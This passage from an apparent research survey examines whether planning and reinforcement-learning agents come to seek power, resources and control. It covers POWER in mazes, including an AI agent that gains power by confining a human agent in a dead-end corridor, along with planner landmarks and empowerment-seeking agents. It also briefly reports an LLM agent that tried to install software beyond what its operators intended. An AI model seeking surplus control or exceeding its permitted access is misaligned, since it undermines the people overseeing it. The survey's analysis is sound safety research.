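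The best action can also be the one that leads to less POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is best two-thirds of the time. The state with more POWER has more options, but for most reward functions going there first is a detour. This is a single small example, and their theorems on when agents tend to seek power require further conditions that rule it out.

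### Longer horizons and a second agent

Mazes have many junctions and dead ends, so they are a better test of where high-POWER states lie. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed POWER across a 7 × 7 maze with 31 open squares in *Instrumental convergence*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When $\gamma$ was 0.01, the squares with the most POWER were junctions, wherever they were in the maze. When $\gamma$ was 0.99, POWER was generally higher towards the centre, from which an agent can reach every part of the maze fairly quickly. This matches the two-room example, where a short-sighted agent does best on a square with many neighbours and a far-sighted one on a square between regions.

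Later in the series, Harris and simonsdsuo added a second agent. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions. The researchers then froze those policies and let the AI agent learn the best response to each. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other. Each agent had 31 possible positions, which gave 961 joint states, and the researchers computed both agents' POWER in every one.

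States that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. For example, with $\gamma$ at 0.1 and the human agent in the same position, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction. Harris and simonsdsuo then repeated the experiment with a rule that the agents could not occupy the same square, so they could get in each other's way. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states.

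| | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both had less POWER when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was inside and the AI was two steps from being able to block the way out. The human's POWER was much lower in those positions.

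An agent can also gain control from a bottleneck by blocking it. In the two-room building, an agent standing in the doorway can reach only three squares within one step, but if nobody can pass it, it confines anyone in a room to nine squares. Counting the squares that the agent itself can reach would not detect this advantage. POWER does detect it, because each agent's reward in the model depends on where both agents are, so the AI agent benefits from being able to control where the human goes.

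That feature of the model also makes the negative correlations less surprising. Because the human's reward depends on the AI's position, an AI with more freedom to move can do more to upset the human's plans, even when the two can walk through each other. The human agent also can't adapt, because its policies are frozen before the AI starts to learn. Conflict would probably be milder if people could respond, or if they didn't care where the AI was. The blocking result seems more likely to carry over to other settings, because it depends on one agent physically shutting another in. But it comes from a single maze, and it reflects the position's average value over many goals, so an AI agent with one particular goal might have no reason to go there.

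The advantage of blocking also appeared quite suddenly as the agents became more far-sighted. Harris and simonsdsuo saw no sign of it until $\gamma$ was somewhere above 0.9, which they write surprised them. Someone who tested the same maze only with more short-sighted agents would not have learned that the corridor was a trap.

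## What do classical planners show about resource subgoals?

A classical planner starts from a complete description of a task, including what each action does. Researchers can therefore prove that a task requires a key or a tank of fuel, rather than infer it from an agent's behaviour.

### Facts, actions and landmarks

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a planning problem by a set of facts that are true at the start, a set of facts that make up the goal, and a set of actions. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, facts that it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and facts that it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. If all the preconditions hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

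$$\bigl(s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)\bigr) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where every goal fact is true.

*Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022) describes a corridor of six cells, numbered here from 0 to 5, with a lock in cell 0, an agent in cell 2 and a key in cell 5. The agent can move to the next cell, pick up or drop the key, and open the lock with it. The goal is only that the lock is open. Holding the key isn't part of the goal, but the agent does it at some point in every plan, so it is a landmark. Being in each of the six cells is a landmark for the same reason. Landmarks depend on the start and goal, unlike bottlenecks such as doorways, which depend only on the map.

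Landmarks often have to come in a certain order. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, use the example of a box that has to go to another city. A truck can take it to the airport, and a plane can take it from there. They define four kinds of ordering between a landmark $A$ and a landmark $B$:

- natural: in every plan, $A$ is true at some time before $B$;
- necessary: $A$ is true immediately before $B$ every time $B$ becomes true;
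- greedy-necessary: $A$ is true immediately before $B$ becomes true for the first time;
- reasonable: a plan can achieve $B$ first, but would then have to undo it to achieve $A$ and achieve it again afterwards.

The box has to be at the airport before it can be in the plane. Loading the truck before driving it to the airport is reasonable but not necessary, because the truck could drive there empty, go back for the box and return.

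### Working back from the goal

Planners can find many landmarks by starting at the goal and asking what must have been true just before. In the corridor, this works as follows:

1. Start with "the lock is open". Only one action achieves this, and it requires the agent to be in cell 0 with the key. Both conditions are landmarks.
2. Take "the agent has the key". The agent can pick up the key wherever the key is, but until somebody moves it, the key can only be in cell 5. Being in cell 5 is therefore a landmark.
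3. Take "the agent is in cell 5". The only way in is from cell 4, so being in cell 4 is a landmark too.
4. Continue until no new landmarks appear.

If several actions could achieve a landmark for the first time, the algorithm keeps only the preconditions they share. With two planes at the airport, "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a landmark, and LAMA can use landmarks of this form. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark by itself, because a plan can use either plane.

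LAMA also builds a graph of how each variable, such as the box's location, can change. It removes one value at a time and checks whether the required value can still be reached from the starting one. If it can't, every plan passes through the removed value. This is much like looking for a bottleneck, but in the graph of a single variable.

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. LAMA therefore uses an approximation. It considers every action that might be the first to achieve a landmark, including some that turn out to be impossible, so it can miss landmarks, but the ones it finds are genuine.

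### What landmarks added to LAMA

Hoffmann and colleagues gave landmarks one by one, as separate goals, to an existing planner. This often saved time but tended to make plans longer, and Richter and Westphal note that it could lead to a dead end in a solvable task. LAMA instead searches for the final goal throughout and uses landmarks to measure its progress. In each state it counts the landmarks it has yet to reach, plus any it has reached and lost but will need again. It favours states with a low count and actions that reach the next landmark.

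LAMA combines this count with an older estimate, the FF heuristic, which measures the distance to the goal in a simplified task where actions never make a fact false. Richter and Westphal tested the combination on the 270 tasks of the 2008 International Planning Competition. A planner scored up to one point per task, depending on how close its plan came to the best one known.

| | FF heuristic only | FF heuristic and landmarks |
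|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, search ignores action costs | 254 | 254 |
| Tasks solved, search considers costs | 223 | 252 |
| Score, search ignores costs | 220 | 229 |
| Score, search considers costs | 201 | 227 |

Landmarks helped most when the search considered action costs, because it then tended to get stuck exploring long, low-cost plans. Used alone, landmarks solved at most 189 tasks. On 1,512 tasks from earlier competitions, where actions had no costs, they raised the number solved only from 1,348 to 1,354. LAMA won its track of the 2008 competition with a score of 236, while the next best planner scored 176. Much of that lead came from LAMA using the rest of its 30 minutes to look for lower-cost plans. The scores in the table use a slightly stricter scale, because Richter and Westphal later found lower-cost plans to compare with.

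### Why keys, vehicles and fuel appear

Many landmarks are resources or forms of access. The box has to go in a plane because no road joins the two cities. If there were a road the truck could use, the plane would no longer be a landmark. In Zenotravel, another standard test, people travel between cities in planes that need fuel. Refuelling is a landmark if the only plane starts with an empty tank, but not if it has enough fuel for the journey.

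One set of tasks in the 2008 competition modeled insider attacks on computer networks. The goal was to obtain sensitive information, and each action's cost represented the risk of exposure. When the planner ignored costs, its plans often involved entering other people's offices or sending viruses by email. When it considered costs, its plans used software in more sophisticated ways. These plans gained the attacker a lot of access, but only because the goal was to obtain information the attacker wasn't supposed to have.

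In all these cases the environment or the goal requires the control. Every plan must include each landmark, so extracting landmarks cannot by itself make an agent seek surplus control. But this assumes that the planner's list of actions is complete. If the list omits asking a caretaker to open the door, the key will be a landmark in the planner's model even though the agent doesn't need it.

A landmark may also give the agent extra control, as when the only key to an office is a master key. Richter and Westphal describe Zhu and Givan's distinction between causal landmarks and accidental effects. A causal landmark is a fact that some action in every plan needs as a precondition. The agent gains access to the other offices in every plan, but no action needs that access, so it is an accidental effect. The agent can't avoid gaining it, though the building's owner could prevent this by cutting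 a separate key for the office.

A landmark can also be something the agent is not allowed to do. In the example of the 130-hour simulation with a 100-hour budget, suppose the planner's list of actions includes charging another team's account, and that this is the only way to get the extra hours. Charging the account is then a landmark. If the list omits that action, the task has no plan, and every fact counts as a landmark because no plan lacks it. The definition is therefore useful only for solvable tasks.

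Landmarks also put no upper limit on what an agent takes. Richter and Westphal found an example in Openstacks, a set of tasks about a factory. Each order occupies a storage space from the time the factory makes its first product until it makes the last, and the aim is to use as few spaces as possible. Starting each order is a landmark, so LAMA's landmark count improved whenever it started one. LAMA therefore started most orders very early and used many spaces at once. In the version that entered the competition, landmarks gave the first plans a 46% higher cost on average. After further search for lower-cost plans, the difference fell to 4%.

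This surplus resource use came from the way LAMA pursued its landmarks. Its landmark count included the orders still to start but did not include the storage they would take up. An agent can therefore take more than it needs because its measure of progress leaves out the resources it uses.

### Buying fuel before the order arrives

Even a planner that minimises cost may acquire more than it turns out to need if it must prepare before it knows its goal. Suppose a truck delivers to three towns, which are 2, 3 and 5 units of fuel away, and only the depot sells fuel. One order will arrive, and each town is equally likely to place it.

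| Town that orders | Fuel bought if the planner knows the order | Fuel bought before the order arrives | Left over from the early purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Far | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.33 | 5 | 1.67 |

A planner that is given the order before it buys gets exactly what the trip requires. One that must buy first and still be able to fill any order buys 5 units, which is 1.67 more than it needs on average. The larger purchase also gives it more control, because a truck with 5 units can reach any of the three towns, while a truck with 2 units can reach only one.

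The planner has no preference for fuel in either case. It buys a surplus because it must buy while the goal is still uncertain, and the surplus would disappear if it could buy after the order arrived. The 1.67 units are surplus only relative to the order that actually arrives. If the goal is instead to be ready for any order, having 5 units is a landmark and none of the fuel is surplus.

The amount of fuel worth buying also depends on how bad it is to fail. Suppose each unit of fuel costs $1 and a missed delivery costs $c$ dollars. Buying 5 units costs $5 and never misses a delivery. Buying 3 units costs $3 and misses one delivery in three, for an expected cost of $3 + c/3$. The cheapest choice is to buy no fuel if a missed delivery costs less than $4.50, 3 units if it costs between $4.50 and $6, and 5 units if it costs more than $6. Buying 2 units is never cheapest. An agent that treats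 failure as very bad will therefore keep reserves even for unlikely requests.

Robotics researchers have built planners that prepare for unknown tasks. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives its tasks one at a time. Asked to clear the dining table, the robot could put a dirty plate on the desk, which is quickest, or in the sink, which will help if the next task is to wash it. Their planner chooses the end state

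$$s_g^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{s \in G_\tau} \Bigl[ V_s(s_0) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\, V_{\tau'}(s) \Bigr],$$

where $G_\tau$ is the set of states in which the present task $\tau$ is done, $V_s(s_0)$ is the cost of getting from the present state $s_0$ to $s$, and the sum is the expected cost of the next task. A neural network estimates the sum, because computing it exactly would take too long.

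In simulated worlds with blocks to move and 20 to 25 possible tasks, anticipating later tasks reduced the total cost by 5% compared with planning for one task at a time. The reduction was 11% when the robot could also rearrange the blocks before it received any task. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) applies the same idea to the exact positions of objects, so a robot can use idle time to make later work easier.

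The sum in the formula closely resembles POWER, except that it averages the lowest cost over many tasks instead of the best value over many reward functions. A robot that reduces the sum therefore becomes better able to do whatever its owner may ask next. But the average includes only tasks that are likely in this household, so the robot has a reason to move the plate to the sink but not to collect the car keys. If the range of possible tasks were wider, it would have reason to prepare for more of them. Because Dhakal and colleagues put this term in the objective, their result shows that preparation can be useful, but it isn't evidence that planners start preparing without being designed to.

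One robot's preparation can get in another's way. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) compares robots that prepare only for their own future tasks with robots that also take each other's future tasks into account. The second approach reduced the total cost by 4.5% in a home with two robots and by 6.7% in a restaurant with three. Compared with no preparation, it reduced the total cost by 10.4% and 20.5%, so robots that prepared only for their own tasks must also have lowered it, but by less.

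### Spare tyres

The outcomes of actions can be uncertain too, and then an agent may need reserves even if its goal is fixed. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, tested landmarks in this setting. Their planner, LAMP, is based on UCT, a method that simulates many possible futures from the present state and favours actions that worked out well. LAMP estimates the value of each action $a$ in state $s$ for reaching the next landmark, $Q_\varphi(s,a)$, and for reaching the final goal, $Q_g(s,a)$. It then picks the action with the highest value of

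$$\alpha\, Q_\varphi(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_g(s,a).$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, LAMP ignores landmarks and is the same as ordinary UCT. When $\alpha$ is 1, it considers only the next landmark.

Landmarks helped a great deal in tasks where the agent could always recover from a mistake. LAMP did significantly better than UCT on 25 of 29 such problems, but on only 11 of 29 problems with dead ends.

The worst results came from a problem in which a car drives through a network of one-way roads. On each move it has a 50% chance of a flat tyre, and only some places have spares. One route keeps to places with spares until the last move, so the car is certain to arrive. The quickest way to the first landmark leaves that route. With at least 500 simulations per decision, ordinary UCT reached the goal every time, while LAMP's success rate was between 8% and 47%, depending on $\alpha$.

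LAMP's landmarks do not include spare tyres, because a car can arrive without one if its tyres stay intact. To find landmarks, Chan and colleagues replace each uncertain action with several deterministic ones, one for each possible outcome. A plan can then use the version of driving in which the tyre stays intact. Because a landmark is something that every successful plan has in common, a list of landmarks leaves out any reserve that matters only when things go wrong.

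UCT had no subgoals in this problem and was rewarded only for reaching the goal, preferably in few moves. It stayed near the spare tyres because too many simulated trips elsewhere failed. This is better evidence than Dhakal and colleagues' that an agent can come to keep reserves without anyone building that into its objective. The spares turn out to be surplus on a trip with no flat tyres, but an overseer who removed them for that reason would make the car much less reliable.

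### Subgoals that people write by hand

Planners can also use subgoals written by people. A macro-operator combines several actions into one, such as filling the tank, driving to a town and unloading. This reduces search, but if filling the tank is part of the macro-operator, the truck will fill up even for a short trip. Some planners learn macro-operators from earlier plans, in which case steps like this come from those plans.

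A hierarchical task network is more flexible. Its methods each break a complex task into an ordered list of subtasks, and the planner applies them until it is left with tasks it can carry out directly. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2026) gives the example of a travel request that breaks down into understanding the request, choosing an outward flight, choosing a return flight and choosing somewhere to stay. If the person who wrote the method had added "reserve a second hotel in case the first falls through", the agent's instructions for every trip would have included this step. The subgoal would reflect the writer's caution, so we could learn very little about the planner from it.

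Hsiao and colleagues gave LLM agents such networks and compared them with agents that received only the overall task. On 43 travel problems, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b never chose the first flight correctly without a network. With a hand-written one, it got the first flight right in 81% of cases, both flights in 60% and the whole booking in 40%. On the hardest block-stacking puzzles, its success rate was about 70% with a hand-written network and below 5% without one. Part of this difference arose because the model, without a network, often read the same two files over and over until it ran out of steps.

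Hsiao and colleagues also had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write networks for the block puzzles and for a game about moving units around a map. These networks worked better than having none, but overall they helped less than the hand-written ones. Hsiao and colleagues attribute this to the LLM-written networks being generally less specific. They measured success, not control, so we can't tell whether LLM-written networks contain more steps that gain access or resources than people's do.

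Hsiao and colleagues do describe one relevant incident, in which an agent wrote a program that needed a Python library the computer didn't have. The agent could have switched to an available library, but it tried to install the missing one from inside its program. The researchers had restricted which files it could read and write, but not what code it could produce. They warn that neither prompt instructions nor the limits in a task network are enough to prevent unintended behaviour, and they recommend a carefully isolated environment. They don't report how often such incidents happened. Still, a task network lists only the steps its author thought of, and an LLM can add its own subgoal while carrying out any of them.

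## What subgoals appear when control itself is rewarded?

The truck buys spare fuel so that it can make a delivery. Researchers have also built agents that have no delivery to make and are rewarded for control itself, usually in the form of empowerment. We should expect these agents to seek control because their designers reward it, but we can still learn which subgoals they develop, and whether these include gathering resources and staying alive.

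### Balancing a pole and damming lava

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) draws on examples of animals that strive for dominance and people who strive for money. It suggests that someone who doesn't know what to do should choose whatever leads to more status, power, money and control. The paper introduces empowerment as a general version of this rule, but only measures it and doesn't use it to choose actions. On an open grid, an agent's empowerment over five steps was 5.93 bits, but near a box it could push, it was as high as 7.79 bits.

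*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) then used empowerment to choose actions. It simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top, and at each step a controller could push the cart left or right. For each option, the controller calculated how much the ten pushes after it could affect the pole's final angle, then chose the option with the higher value. The controller balanced the pole without being given that goal. When the pole is near the vertical, the pushes can still bring it to many different angles, but once it leans too far, it will fall whatever the controller does, so empowerment is zero.

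Mohamed and Rezende applied the idea to agents that learned from images. Their agent looked five steps ahead and took the action that it expected to leave it with the most empowerment. In one maze, lava spread from a source and would eventually fill every corridor. The agent could lay bricks, and it protected itself by walling off the entrance to a corridor. In another simulation, a predator chased the agent and sent it to a random place after each capture. The agent learned to escape. The reward had no term for walls or predators, but both lava and capture would have reduced the agent's control.

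### Skills that can be told apart

These agents measured their control by imagining fixed sequences of actions, as if they would carry them out with their eyes shut. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced the sequences with options, which can respond to what happens. They maximised the mutual information between the agent's choice of option, $\Omega$, and the state $s_f$ where the option ends:

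$$I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0) = H(\Omega \mid s_0) - H(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the agent chooses among many options. The second is small if the final state reveals which one it chose. To estimate this, Gregor and colleagues trained a classifier $q$ to infer the option from the final state, and gave the agent the reward

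$$r = \log q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega \mid s_0),$$

where $p$ is the probability with which the agent picks that option. With 30 equally likely options, the reward is about 4.9 bits if the classifier is certain of the right answer and zero if it does no better than chance. Two options that always end in the same place confuse the classifier, so training pushes them apart.

On a small grid, the 30 options learned to go to different places. A second version of the algorithm used the agent's individual actions in place of a separate list of options. In a building with four rooms, where a random walk rarely leaves the room it starts in, this agent went straight through the doorways, and its end points were spread almost evenly across the places it could reach. In a world with three movable blocks, it first learned to visit different squares and later to push the blocks around, which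 gave it control over roughly 1,200 outcomes. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) found that the second version's rewards are biased when the environment involves chance, so it can fall short of maximum empowerment.

Gregor and colleagues also built a grid to show why it matters that options can react to where the agent is. The grid has an open square in the middle, patterned like a checkerboard, where the agent can move only sideways on some cells and only up or down on the others. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. By the older measure, the agent has most control in the corridor by that corner, so an agent that maximised this measure would stay there. An agent that checks where it is can cross the square safely, and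 Gregor and colleagues' agent learned options for reaching different parts of it. Two agents that seek control may therefore head for opposite places if they measure control differently.

The first version of the algorithm discouraged the agent from exploring, a weakness that comes up again in later work. When the agent reached somewhere new, the classifier hadn't yet learned to recognise it, so the reward was low and the agent tended to stay away. The method described the options in familiar territory well but was poor at extending that territory.

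*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018) made this kind of learning more practical. As *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) explains, a classifier predicts the agent's skill from its current state, and the agent's reward rises with the classifier's success. According to *The Journey is the Reward* (2019), drawing skills from a fixed distribution and encouraging varied actions made training stable enough for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints. One of the learned skills often solved a standard benchmark task, although the agent had never been rewarded for that task.

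### Having many skills and finding a good place to use them

An agent can learn many distinguishable skills without ever seeking control. In the earlier building with two 3 × 3 rooms and a doorway, suppose the agent starts each episode in a corner far from the doorway, and each skill lasts three steps. It can reach eight squares, so it can learn at most eight distinguishable skills, or 3 bits. Once it has learned them, it has no reason to go anywhere else. An agent that seeks empowerment would first walk four steps to the doorway, where 15 such skills are possible, or 3.91 bits.

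The reward for skill learning also doesn't depend on what the agent can do after a skill ends. A skill that finishes in a cupboard with no way out earns as much as one that finishes in the main hall, if the classifier recognises both. DIAYN and the options in Variational Intrinsic Control can therefore produce subgoals that reduce control. Gregor and colleagues described an agent that aims for states with many options as a separate use of their method. They added that it should aim for the states where it will have most control after learning, even if it can't yet do much there.

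*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) showed that a hierarchy can extend skill learning to much larger areas. The lowest level learns to reach goals in an area around the agent, and also learns how large that area can be. Each higher level uses the goals of the level below as its actions, so it can cover a larger area with a few decisions. With four levels, a simulated ant, a four-legged robot often used in such tests, learned skills that covered an area more than 100 times larger than in earlier work. Agents with more levels did better than agents with fewer. The method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that the goals are spread evenly over a region. It still aimed to give the agent as many skills as possible, rather than to find a better place to start from.

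### One policy to gain control and another to use it

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, turned skill learning into a way of seeking control. One policy moves the agent to a state from which it can carry out many skills, and a second policy carries them out. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the control-seeking policy for 100 steps.
2. Draw a skill $z$ at random and run the skill policy with it for the rest of the episode.
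3. Train a classifier to identify $z$ from the state $s$ where the skill began and a later state $s_+$.
4. Reward the skill policy for reaching states that make $z$ easy to identify.
5. At each state the control-seeking policy visits, estimate how well the skill policy would score from there, averaged over eight random skills. Use that average as the control-seeking policy's reward.

The classifier's score for a skill is

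$$f(s, s_+, z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, z^\top \bigl(\phi(s_+) - \phi(s)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is a learned description of a state and $\tau$ is a constant. The skill $z$ is a direction, and the score is high if the description changes in that direction. For the ant, $z$ consists of two numbers, so it works much like a compass bearing. A state beside a wall is a poor starting point because some bearings lead into the wall. In theory, the average in the last step is a lower bound on the state's empowerment.

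Ji and colleagues tried this on three tasks with continuous movement:

| Task | What counted as control | Where the control-seeking policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in an arena | All 42 numbers that describe the ant and a ball | The middle of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| Ant with a ball | The ball's position | The ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
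| Gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Behind the blocks | Knocked them in different directions |

They describe the first policy as building up power and the skills as using it up. Kicking the ball into a corner, for example, leaves fewer directions to kick it next time.

Ji and colleagues compared this with two older methods, Mohamed and Rezende's and a 2021 method called LatentGCE, both of which measure control over fixed action sequences. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, and in both ant tasks the ant mostly stayed where it was. With LatentGCE, the ant barely moved in the first task. In the second, when it did reach the ball, it kicked the ball into the corner where it would have the least control over it. In the gripper task, the gripper disturbed the blocks under both methods but didn't stay close to them. No complete public code existed for either method, so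 Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, and other versions might do somewhat better.

Starting each skill where the control-seeking policy had stopped also mattered. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, each from the usual starting position, the agent still learned sensible skills there, but the control-seeking policy no longer reliably found the middle of the arena or the blocks. The agent had never practised its skills in those places, so it had little information about how useful they were there.

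The hardest test was Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The game lists 22 achievements, which Ji and colleagues used to evaluate the agents but not to reward them. After a billion steps, the agents reached 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent that explored without task rewards. In one episode, the control-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills then led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. The agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, and built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared.

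Building a crafting table is a particularly clear example of a subgoal that gains the agent control. It uses up wood but lets the agent make tools it couldn't make before. An agent that simply preferred to hold as much wood as possible would not have built one.

### Control over what?

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only control over the inventory, which they described with 12 numbers. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain control by learning to set these levels, for example by lowering its health on purpose.

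That choice explains much of the gathering. An agent changes its inventory by collecting, making or using things, so a skill has to involve at least one of these for the classifier to recognise it. The survival behaviour is better evidence that rewarding control leads to further subgoals, because enemies are not part of the inventory. They matter only because a dead agent can't change what it holds. The shelters are harder to interpret because placing a plant or a table uses up materials and so changes the inventory. Some of the building could therefore be a by-product of learning distinguishable skills. Running the agents in a version of the game without enemies would help show whether they build for protection.

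The ant tasks show the effect of this choice most directly. The body and arena were the same, but the ant went to the middle when all 42 numbers counted and to the ball when only the ball's position did. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the ant also started much closer to the ball in the second task.)

Agents can find trivial ways to gain control if tiny differences in movement count. In a continuous world, an agent can in principle have unlimited empowerment, because a classifier can learn to tell apart movements that are almost identical. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's inputs so that skills had to differ by more than the noise to be told apart. Even so, one version of their method gave the ant a high empowerment score for small movements that hardly took it anywhere. A more flexible classifier also raised the ant's estimated empowerment but made its behaviour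 worse, and in the ball task the ant's skills barely moved the ball.

Klyubin and colleagues described a harmless case of this in another paper from 2005. Suppose an animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Evolution that favoured empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash was useless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the problem to computer games, which offer many states and a lot of control over them. An agent that maximises empowerment can get stuck playing with an object that offers the same, much as some people get stuck on games.

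The same paper suggests that other agents could break the habit by making the toy less predictable or by competing for it. But other agents can also become targets of control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two mechanically connected agents each maximised their own empowerment, with no reward for dominating or cooperating. They formed a dominance hierarchy when one was stronger and cooperated when their strength was similar. This suggests that a reward for control may be fairly harmless among equals but much less so when one agent is stronger than those around it.

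### How much of the Crafter score came from seeking control?

The number of achievements is an imperfect guide to how well the agents maximised empowerment. To estimate empowerment properly, the skill policy's reward has to include a correction term, which compares the score of the agent's skill with the scores of other skills. This term discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues therefore left it out for the first 30% of training, phased it in over the next 50% and kept it in full for the rest. They also tried the two extremes in Crafter:

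| Correction term | Achievements | Empowerment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phased in | 7–8 | The highest valid estimate |
| Left out throughout | More than 9 | No longer valid |
| Included throughout | Far fewer | Much lower |

The agents did best on achievements when their reward was furthest from a true measure of empowerment. Some of the gathering and tool-making in the main result may therefore have come from the extra exploration early in training. The agent in the third row also ended up with less empowerment by its own measure, so it seems to have failed to discover what would have given it more control. Its result doesn't show that a faithful reward for control leads agents away from resources.

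The comparison with the earlier score of 5.5 is also less even than it looks, because the agents had nearly twice as much simulated play as the stated budget. To train the classifier, Ji and colleagues copied the game partway through an episode and tried out new skills in the copies, which added 0.9 simulator steps for every step they counted. The extra steps trained the classifier that determined the policies' rewards, but not the policies. A robot in the real world couldn't copy its surroundings this way.

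The achievement scores are averages over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. The evidence for particular behaviours is weaker. The examples of tool use, shelter and fighting all come from one run. Pictures from the other four runs show that those agents also placed objects around themselves, but Ji and colleagues chose which episodes to show, so we can't tell from the pictures how often an agent built a shelter or whether the shelter kept it alive.

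Ji and colleagues also trained an agent whose only reward was 1 point for each step it survived. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They give no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was. The result still suggests that the crafting came from the reward for control, because an agent in the same world did not learn it under a different reward.

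That result also makes it risky to generalise from these agents to ordinary ones. The closest thing to a task in Ji and colleagues' experiments is staying alive, and the agent given that task apparently had little use for most of what the game offered. A harder task might have required more tools, but then the game itself would have given the agent a reason to make them.

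## Do subgoals learned from task reward alone lead to gathering resources and control?

The agents that collected wood and built shelters in Ji and colleagues' experiments were rewarded for control. An agent that learns its subgoals from an ordinary task is a better test of whether learning itself favours control, because its reward has no term for control. Researchers have built several such agents, and some researchers closely examined the subgoals their agents learned.

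### How reward shapes a subgoal

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a video-game agent whose manager sets a direction instead of a destination. A neural network turns the screen into a vector $s_t$, and the manager's subgoal $g_t$ is a direction in which that vector should change over the next ten steps. Training adjusts the manager's weights $\theta$ by

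$$\nabla g_t = A_t \, \nabla_\theta \cos\bigl(s_{t+10} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $A_t$ is the reward the agent went on to collect, minus the reward that another part of the network had predicted. If the result was better than predicted, the update turns $g_t$ towards the direction in which the game actually changed. If it was worse, the update turns $g_t$ away. The rule treats picking up a key and dropping it in the same way, so any preference for keys has to come from the rewards that follow. The worker earns the task reward as well as a bonus for moving in the manager's direction.

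*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, which controls a simulated ant. Its subgoals are positions for the ant's body and limbs, and its manager learns to estimate how much task reward will follow each one. The worker changes as it learns, so a subgoal that once made the ant turn left may later make it walk straight. To reuse old experience, HIRO replaces each old subgoal with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the old actions.

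*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on futures the model predicts. Every eight steps, its manager picks a code, which a decoder turns into a description of a whole state for the worker to reach. The model can also turn this description into a picture, so people can see what the manager chose. The worker gets reward only for reaching these states. The manager gets the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, weighted a tenth as much, so its subgoals don't come from task reward alone.

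### When the subgoals disappear

Option-critic comes closest to using task reward and nothing else. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, chose only the number of options and let training settle what each one did and when it ended. The options have no explicit subgoals, but the places where they tend to end are a rough equivalent. After each step, the algorithm computes the advantage of the current option $\omega$ in the new state $s$:

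$$A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s, \omega)$ is the expected reward from continuing the option, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward from choosing again. Training makes the option more likely to end in $s$ when the advantage is negative and less likely when it is positive.

In a grid with four rooms, the options became most likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told the algorithm where the doorways were. This fits Solway and colleagues' finding that doorways are good places to divide up a map. However, the goal was itself in a doorway for the first 1,000 episodes, which weakens this evidence. When the goal moved to a random place in one of the rooms, the agent recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions.

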